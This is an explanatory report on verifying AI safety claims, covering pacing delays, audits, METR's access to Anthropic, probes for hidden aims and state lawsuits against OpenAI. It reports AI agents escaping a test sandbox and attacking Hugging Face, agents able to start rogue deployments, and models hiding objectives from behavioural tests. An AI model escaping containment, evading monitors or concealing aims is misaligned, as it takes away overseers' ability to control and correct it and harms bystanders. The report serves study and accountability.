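Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. If the company does this every time, Lifland expects it to have more effect than the six-week delay. In his group's modelling, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest model and found that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.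 Research would continue during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These results depend on a forecasting model that nobody can test against a real case of AI automating its own research. Lifland stresses that his estimates for waiting periods are the middle of a very wide range. The exact figures matter less than the result that a short delay repeated for every model has more effect than a longer one applied once.

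The estimate of two to three days covers only part of what the delay was for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a hostile government from stealing the model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive as soon as they would have without it. But Amodei presented the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", and it is a poor example of slowing down.

Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's first proposal was like slowing down to 50. After seeing the numbers, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction, but would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

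### A sacrifice outsiders can measure

In a smaller gesture that is easier to evaluate, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing it in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

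Those figures let readers judge how much hacking ability Moonshot sacrificed. The model failed 19% of the test's tasks, about twice the 9.5% it would have failed without the change. But it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Its score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, so that anyone with enough computing power could run it. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it released the weights. The weights became public on 4 November, so outsiders can now run the hacking test and see whether they also get about 81%. But they would need the unfiltered version to confirm the 90.5%.

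Publishing the weights makes the claim easier to check, but it also makes the remaining danger harder to control. Moonshot cannot withdraw the model if criminals misuse it, and a skilled user could train some of the removed knowledge back in. Removing the material is still a more lasting precaution than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who gets past a refusal can get the knowledge from the model.

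Moonshot probably gave up little through its restraint, and its model could still solve four-fifths of the test. Anthropic may have given up far more by delaying its training run. In Moonshot's case, though, a sceptic can find out part of what happened without asking the company.

### Alarm as marketing

By September 2026, many AI executives were calling for restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours one Saturday. Condon reports that President Trump, however, considers fears about AI overblown and told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

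In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses public fear to get rules that suit its own business. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had used the same phrase about Amodei's plan for legislation.

Amodei answered in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about AI even though people accused it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. His November proposals would let the government block Anthropic's own models. He also opposed using new federal rules to weaken companies'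 existing liability for harm, although a company seeking protection would presumably want weaker liability.

These replies count against the idea that Anthropic simply wants easy rules. They do not fully answer Sacks, because a rule can be costly for a rich company and even more costly for a smaller one trying to catch up, and an exemption protects a start-up only until it grows. Evidence about whether the rules are fair to newcomers also does little to settle whether the danger is real, and vice versa.

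Anthropic benefits from its reputation, as Amodei openly acknowledges. He writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a strong force for improving the industry.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that applicants who want to fit in may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which could lead competitors to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

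A company can profit from a true warning, just as a doctor can earn money by correctly recommending an operation. The profit is a reason to seek an independent assessment, which is easier to get for a finished model than for a decision not to train one.

### Do warnings raise or lower trust?

Gioino thinks Amodei's talk of safety puts off the general public, and points to an Anthropic television advertisement. It opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman said he at first thought it was satire.

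Gioino's argument draws on the Quinnipiac poll on trust in AI and on surveys by Gallup and Pew. Gallup found that nearly half of American adults under 30 believed AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before. Trust in businesses' use of AI had also fallen after two years of gains. Pew found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and that only a small minority expected its overall effect over the next 20 years to be positive.

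None of the results Gioino cites can show that warnings caused the worry, because none compares people who heard the warnings with people who did not. The timing also fits her explanation poorly, because AI executives were already warning about catastrophe while trust was rising. In May 2023, Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. People may have become more worried since then because of lost jobs, bad experiences with chatbots or news of real incidents. Amodei's explanation, that the industry has not yet delivered enough benefits, is also untested.

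Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements, in case these made people think of crashes. Modern airlines can keep quiet about safety because regulators inspect their aircraft anyway, which also weakens the comparison with AI companies. If AI companies stopped talking about danger, the public would lose one of its main sources of information about it.

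To separate the effects of a company's warning, researchers could show it to a random half of a large sample, then ask everyone how much they trust the company, how much they trust AI in general, and whether they would check a chatbot's medical advice before following it. The warning might well raise trust in the company and lower trust in AI in general. If it also led more people to check the advice, the fall in trust in AI would be a good result.

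## What outside testing and audits can verify

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) concluded that outsiders could not rely on an AI company's good intentions. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that other people could test with evidence. They proposed ten ways to make this easier. Some were institutional, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Others were technical, such as logs of how engineers built a system and secure chips that can prove which program ran.

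Most of these proposals now exist in some form. How much an audit or a secure chip can prove depends on what the company has claimed.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed a process | "We finished the biological tests before release" | Dated records and interviews with staff |
| A capability is present | "The model can find unknown flaws in software" | One success that an expert can repeat |
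| A harmful response is rare | "It gives bomb-making advice less than once in 10,000 requests" | A large sample of realistic requests |
| A hidden aim is absent | "The model is not secretly working against its users" | No settled method |

An ordinary auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would, such as whether OpenAI gave its superalignment team the computing power it had pledged. But a company can follow a poor process perfectly, so this kind of check, like a management-system certificate, can't show that the process is good.

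One success is enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model writes a program that breaks into a well-defended system, an expert can run the program and watch it work. A failed attempt is much less conclusive, because better instructions or more computing time might have led to success. Safety claims usually depend on failed attempts. A developer that says its model can't help design a weapon is predicting that nobody will find a way to make it help.

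The calculation for Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs generalises to other rare harms. If a harm occurs at a rate of p per test, the chance of seeing none in 3/p tests is about 5%. A claim of "less than once in 10,000" therefore needs about 30,000 clean tests, and "less than once in a million" needs about three million. Even then, the result applies only to requests like those tested, and only if the model didn't behave better because it recognised the test.

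No such formula exists for hidden aims.

### Why a clean record can't rule out a hidden aim

Seth and Sankarapu published the fullest version of this argument in May 2026. It runs as follows.

1. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't slip out of human control and can't cause a catastrophe.
2. Most of the available evidence is behavioural, which means that testers gave a model tasks and recorded what it did.
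3. That record can't distinguish a model that hides an objective throughout testing from one that has none.
4. Evidence from inside the model might do so, but independent verifiers rarely have the necessary access, and the methods are still immature.

They conclude that current safety claims about hidden aims provide only fragile assurance, even when anyone can rerun the tests, because the claims go further than test evidence can support.

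Behavioural tests can reveal a hidden aim only if the model sometimes fails to conceal it. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the model then passes 500 tests. If a model with such an aim would conceal it every time, the customer's estimate should stay at 10%. If it would reveal the aim in 1% of tests, the chance of 500 clean results is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and the estimate should fall to less than 0.1%. Behavioural tests are therefore useful against clumsy concealment but lose their value as models get better at it. Testers can't easily tell from the outside how good a particular model has become.

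California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a description means little unless the developer can establish that its model has no dangerous hidden properties. That inference is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, a company can obey the law without proving this.

### The audit gap in 21 laws and policies

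The audit gap is the difference between the access needed to verify a safety claim and the access independent verifiers have. Seth and Sankarapu measure it on a five-level scale.

| Level of access | What the verifier can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers and actions |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as summaries of the training data |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal calculations, under contract or on secure computers |
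| White-box | All of the model's weights, its training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever the law entitles officials to see |

Researchers used a three-colour scale to rate 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. Green meant that independent verifiers could routinely check the claims, amber that they could do so partly or under special arrangements, and red that they would need access nobody currently gives them on a large scale. Sixteen were amber. The three red ones were the European Union's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify was partly green, and a United Nations resolution received no colour.

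The colours depend more on judgement than the definition suggests. Eight of the amber entries assume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so under a strict reading of the definition they would be green. South Korea's law is amber and California's is red, although both entries list the same access. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

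The paper acknowledges some of this and tests how much it matters by recolouring the five most debatable amber entries. Even with all five green for simpler claims, such as those about bias, at least 17 of the 21 still had a gap for some kind of claim. But the test still assumes that nobody can verify the absence of a hidden aim, so it mostly repeats the argument. The inventory is more useful for showing how often laws accept a company's documents as evidence than for ranking countries' laws.

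### Evidence from inside the model

When a language model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program called a linear probe to recognise patterns in them. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even with a 1% error rate, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 99 in 100 alarms would be false. Investigators could still use the probe to decide where to look first, but it would be much weaker support for a public claim that a model doesn't deceive anyone.

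In one experiment, teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools, which help people examine a model's workings, did considerably better than a team without access to the training data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of access to the data.

Critics of the proposal think these methods are too immature for regulators to rely on. A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception, and a company could train a model to pass the probe's test. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, since the proposal could replace one fragile assurance with another. They suggest a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of evidence. The evidence would have to show that a probe detects the relevant pattern, that disabling the parts of the model that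 seem responsible changes its behaviour, and, through comparison with an earlier version, that the pattern arose during safety training.

An independent body would set the minimum standards before the trial, and the verifier would publish the result even if it was a failure. Part of the trial could run today on secure computers, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of size). The full set of tests can't yet be run on models with more than 400 billion. If the trial didn't work, Seth and Sankarapu would want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

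Another objection is that people often make good decisions without proof. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines based on tests that can't rule out every fault. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how a wing or a pill can fail, and that nobody knows the corresponding limits for advanced AI. Their reply is fair for a model with wide powers, but weaker when a hospital uses a chatbot to draft letters and a doctor checks each one. The worst likely result there is a bad letter, so the hospital can accept some uncertainty about the model's aims.

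Developers can extend the hospital's approach to riskier work by limiting what a model could do if it had a hidden aim. The claim then concerns the monitoring and restrictions around the model, which testers can attack directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research researcher spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and reported in October 2026 that they had found a number of new weaknesses. METR had also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

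### What METR could see at Anthropic

Seth and Sankarapu based their coding on the access that evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic has since offered one evaluator much more. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It wanted to be publicly accountable but said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It reasoned that outsiders could see the evidence and report their conclusions.

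Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes their access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive material.

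Two METR reviews from the following weeks show why the right to publish and the right to redact need separate attention.

| | Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | Assessment of research speed, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or it could block the review | Any non-public information |
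| What Anthropic did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that predated the October announcement. They called their review relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future. Anthropic had more power over that review but didn't use it, probably because a short commentary on one document contained few secrets compared with the November assessment. An evaluator with better access learns more that the company wants to keep private, so the resulting report may have to leave more out.

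METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It freely shared its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

The missing evidence matters because the conclusions involved a lot of judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An outside statistician with all the data might reasonably have chosen a different headline figure.

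Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative about the speed-up than the public wording. In Anthropic's defense, the company judged in the private report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

An earlier review seems to have had more direct results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

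These reviews relied mainly on documents, data and interviews. Such evidence works well for checking how fast a company's research is moving or whether its report matches its records, but it wouldn't settle whether Claude has a hidden aim, even if every page were public.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would like evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators' work. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example and says a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can,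 which is not true of the November assessment.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

METR is funded by donations. AI companies give it access and free credit for using their models, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for access.

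*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

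METR's autumn reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company, so METR's staff evidently could disagree with people they knew. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic could let its arrangement with METR lapse after an unwelcome report, and the next evaluator would notice.

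Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

Some of the best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. In that half, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These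 auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few people outside the AI companies know how to test a frontier model. Many of those few have worked at one of the companies or have friends there. A central fund and repeated measurements would be easier to copy than random assignment. Bringing in more outsiders also gives thieves more places to steal secrets from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

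Governments have started to ask for outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

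The companies will therefore hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. They will also hire them a month before the deadline for publishing the minimum standards. An auditor could use that month to learn how a company works or to check its existing promises, but could hardly certify that the company meets standards that haven't been published.

A new Illinois law is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a legal duty prevents a developer from dropping the audit after a bad year, though it doesn't by itself make auditors strict.

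"Audited" could easily become another safety word that people trust without knowing what it covers. Accountants have long complained of an "expectation gap" because investors take a clean audit to mean that a company is sound, when it mainly means that the accounts give a fair picture. The word is even less precise in AI. METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to explain that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Companies may soon advertise an outside audit whether they gave the evaluator two weeks with an API or three months with their records.

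An audit statement would be harder to misread if it said which claim was examined, what access the auditor had, who paid for the audit and what the company removed. METR's redaction statements already cover part of this. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

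Users can check some process claims without an auditor. Suppose a stranger runs a financial advice bot on the messaging service Telegram and says a well-known safety filter screens every answer. Users can't see whether the filter is on. In March 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets users check, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

The developer runs the filter, whose code is public, in a sealed part of a computer called a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash of the code, and the developer then loads the bot, whose instructions stay private. For each answer, the environment signs a short statement containing the hash of the code and a hash of the question and answer. The user computes the same hashes and compares them with the signed ones. If the developer has altered a single line of the filter, the code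 hashes won't match.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system by altering the filter's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times. The check caught every change. The bot took between 25% and 38% longer to respond, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one.

A valid proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter can still be wrong. In tests, a filter called Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, so the other 46% would get through with a valid proof. Dishonest developers could also study the public filter and design a bot to get past it. A flaw in the surrounding program might let the bot avoid the filter altogether. Users also have to trust Amazon, which ran the hardware in this case.

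For these reasons, Jin and colleagues write that nobody should interpret or advertise their system as proof of safety. They suggest that users ask for proof of a filter that experts consider good, since few users will evaluate one themselves. The name "proof-of-guardrail" won't discourage people from reading it as proof of safety, because "proof" sounds conclusive and people already misunderstand "guardrail".

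Even so, the technique solves a real problem. Customers currently have to trust that the model answering them is the same one that passed a set of tests, and related systems can prove that it is.

### Models used only inside the company

An audit of a product may miss the company's most capable model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Customers would have learned little about Model 2 from tests of Mythos 5. The blog lists several possible reasons Anthropic kept Model 2 private, including that it was built for internal tasks or was too dangerous to release.

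A private model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. Thieves may steal it, staff may misuse it, or it may act on its own inside the company's systems, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face. In January 2025, METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should publish their rules for developing and using private models. It also called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a company is breaking those rules.

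In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. The agents couldn't yet have made those deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline the second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

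## When a safety claim becomes a legal claim

Unlike a request from an outside evaluator, a subpoena legally requires an AI company to respond. In 2026, American states and the federal government began using their legal powers to investigate whether AI developers had told the truth about safety, mostly under consumer protection laws decades older than ChatGPT. California and New York have also passed laws specifically for developers of the most powerful models.

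### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

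State laws are often similar. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office against OpenAI, Florida's courts ask whether a claim, omission or practice is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment.

The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand a claim. If a company aims an advertisement at teenagers, that means an ordinary teenager. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways, one of them false, the company is responsible for the false meaning. This matters for words such as "guardrails" and "red-teamed", which a company and its customers may understand differently.

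A company also needs substantiation, meaning a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertises a refusal rate it never measured can therefore break the law even if the figure turns out to be right. How much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts would expect. A company that advertises "independent tests show" must have independent tests, but it doesn't have to publish them, so the public may be unable to check a claim that the law requires the company to support.

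Puffery is vague praise or obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take as fact, such as "the best coffee in the world". It is generally legal. This is one reason vague safety language is weak evidence of safety, because a careless company can use it with little fear of a lawsuit.

### Three sentences put to the test

"We care about safety" is probably puffery, because nobody can measure how much a company cares and a reasonable customer would learn little from the sentence. Context can change that. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its commitment to safety. In 2012, a federal judge refused to dismiss those statements as puffery. Massey had also published accident rates, which the shareholders said were false. A general boast is riskier when a company attaches figures to it.

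"Safe for teenagers" is much closer to a factual claim. Parents would take it seriously, and the FTC presumes that safety claims are material. But its meaning is unclear. Many parents would expect the chatbot not to encourage self-harm and to have some way of recognising a child, though they wouldn't expect it never to give a bad answer. The company would need evidence for the meanings that parents reasonably take from the claim, so testing for swear words wouldn't be enough.

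"Blocks 99% of such requests" is plainly a factual claim. Even if the figure is accurate for the company's own test, a customer would probably assume it also holds for real users' requests. If the model refuses only 70% of those, the advertisement is misleading.

Regulators have already challenged accuracy figures that AI companies gave to customers. In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it was right only 53% of the time on general writing. Workado settled. A year earlier, Texas had settled with Pieces Technologies, which told hospitals that its AI product's "severe" error rate was below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing.

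So the sentence that gives a buyer the most information is also the easiest one for a regulator to prove false.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes the suit as apparently the first by an American state against the company. The state accuses them of deception, negligence and creating a public nuisance, among other things. It presents its evidence as a long narrative, so the table matches the main facts it alleges to the statements it calls false.

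| Statement | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1–2%, much of it on old chips |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | The free version doesn't check users' ages, and parents get warnings only if they link accounts, and then only in "limited situations" |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI cut the evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week so that it could launch a day before Google, and Altman overruled staff who wanted longer |
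| ChatGPT can handle complex tasks | It gives wrong medical and tax advice, and courts have fined lawyers who relied on cases it invented |

The first statement is the closest to puffery. The allegation about computing power makes it more concrete, though a court could still decide that no ordinary user chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its chips. Florida took much of that account from a New Yorker article and dates the pledge to 2022, although OpenAI announced it in July 2023.

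The statement about testing should be easier to judge, because OpenAI's records would show how long the evaluation took and who asked for more time. Florida quotes an unnamed employee who said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. It also notes that members of the testing team later admitted the process had been "squeezed". But a week of testing isn't necessarily inadequate, and the state must also identify where OpenAI told consumers that its testing was adequate. The advertisements it describes are mostly about what ChatGPT can do, such as helping to run a farm or a family tamale business.

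To support its claim about teenagers, Florida cites researchers who posed as teenagers and received detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury, usually after a brief warning. It also describes deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In his family's lawsuit, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. One death doesn't show how often the safeguards fail, but it is relevant to a parent deciding whether to accept a claim that ChatGPT is safe.

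On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Perry (2026) in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The request is the latest reported step in the case, and Florida's prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation.

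### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's risks. The state is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models, Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*.

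These suits also cover the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, a coalition of states had already challenged OpenAI's account of that incident in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). OpenAI had described its test environment as secure and isolated, but the states said it was neither, because an agent had escaped through a software flaw and reached the internet. They also objected that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting risky hacking. The word "isolated" is more useful to a court than "safe" because engineers can establish whether a network had a way out.

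OpenAI's fullest reply concerns teenagers. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. OpenAI wants states to work on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

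The average is a poor guide to the teenagers the states worry about most. If one in 100 teenagers spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, that would add only three minutes to the average.

OpenAI introduced the version for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. That timing could help OpenAI resist an order to change the product, though it wouldn't show that the company's earlier claims were true when it made them. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. OpenAI said of the rogue agents that it was still reviewing its misaligned models but had found nothing close to the July incident.

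### California and the test environment

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The case is mainly about what happens inside the company. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, sealed computer environments strong enough to prevent an escape.

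California alleges that, despite those assurances, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The state claims that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

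These allegations are specific enough for a court to test. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and nobody noticed an attack for days, the promise looks false. OpenAI could answer that it promised a process and that no monitoring system catches everything. "Loss of control" also needs a definition, because it could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one attacking a hospital.

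Materiality is a harder question, because someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI seals its test computers, and Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, not as a customer who had believed an advertisement. California is also suing for public nuisance, which avoids this problem because it concerns harm to the public and does not require a false statement.

Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. No steps after filing have been reported in California's case or the eight October suits. None of the ten state cases has produced a reported ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

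### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The confirmation came one day after leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

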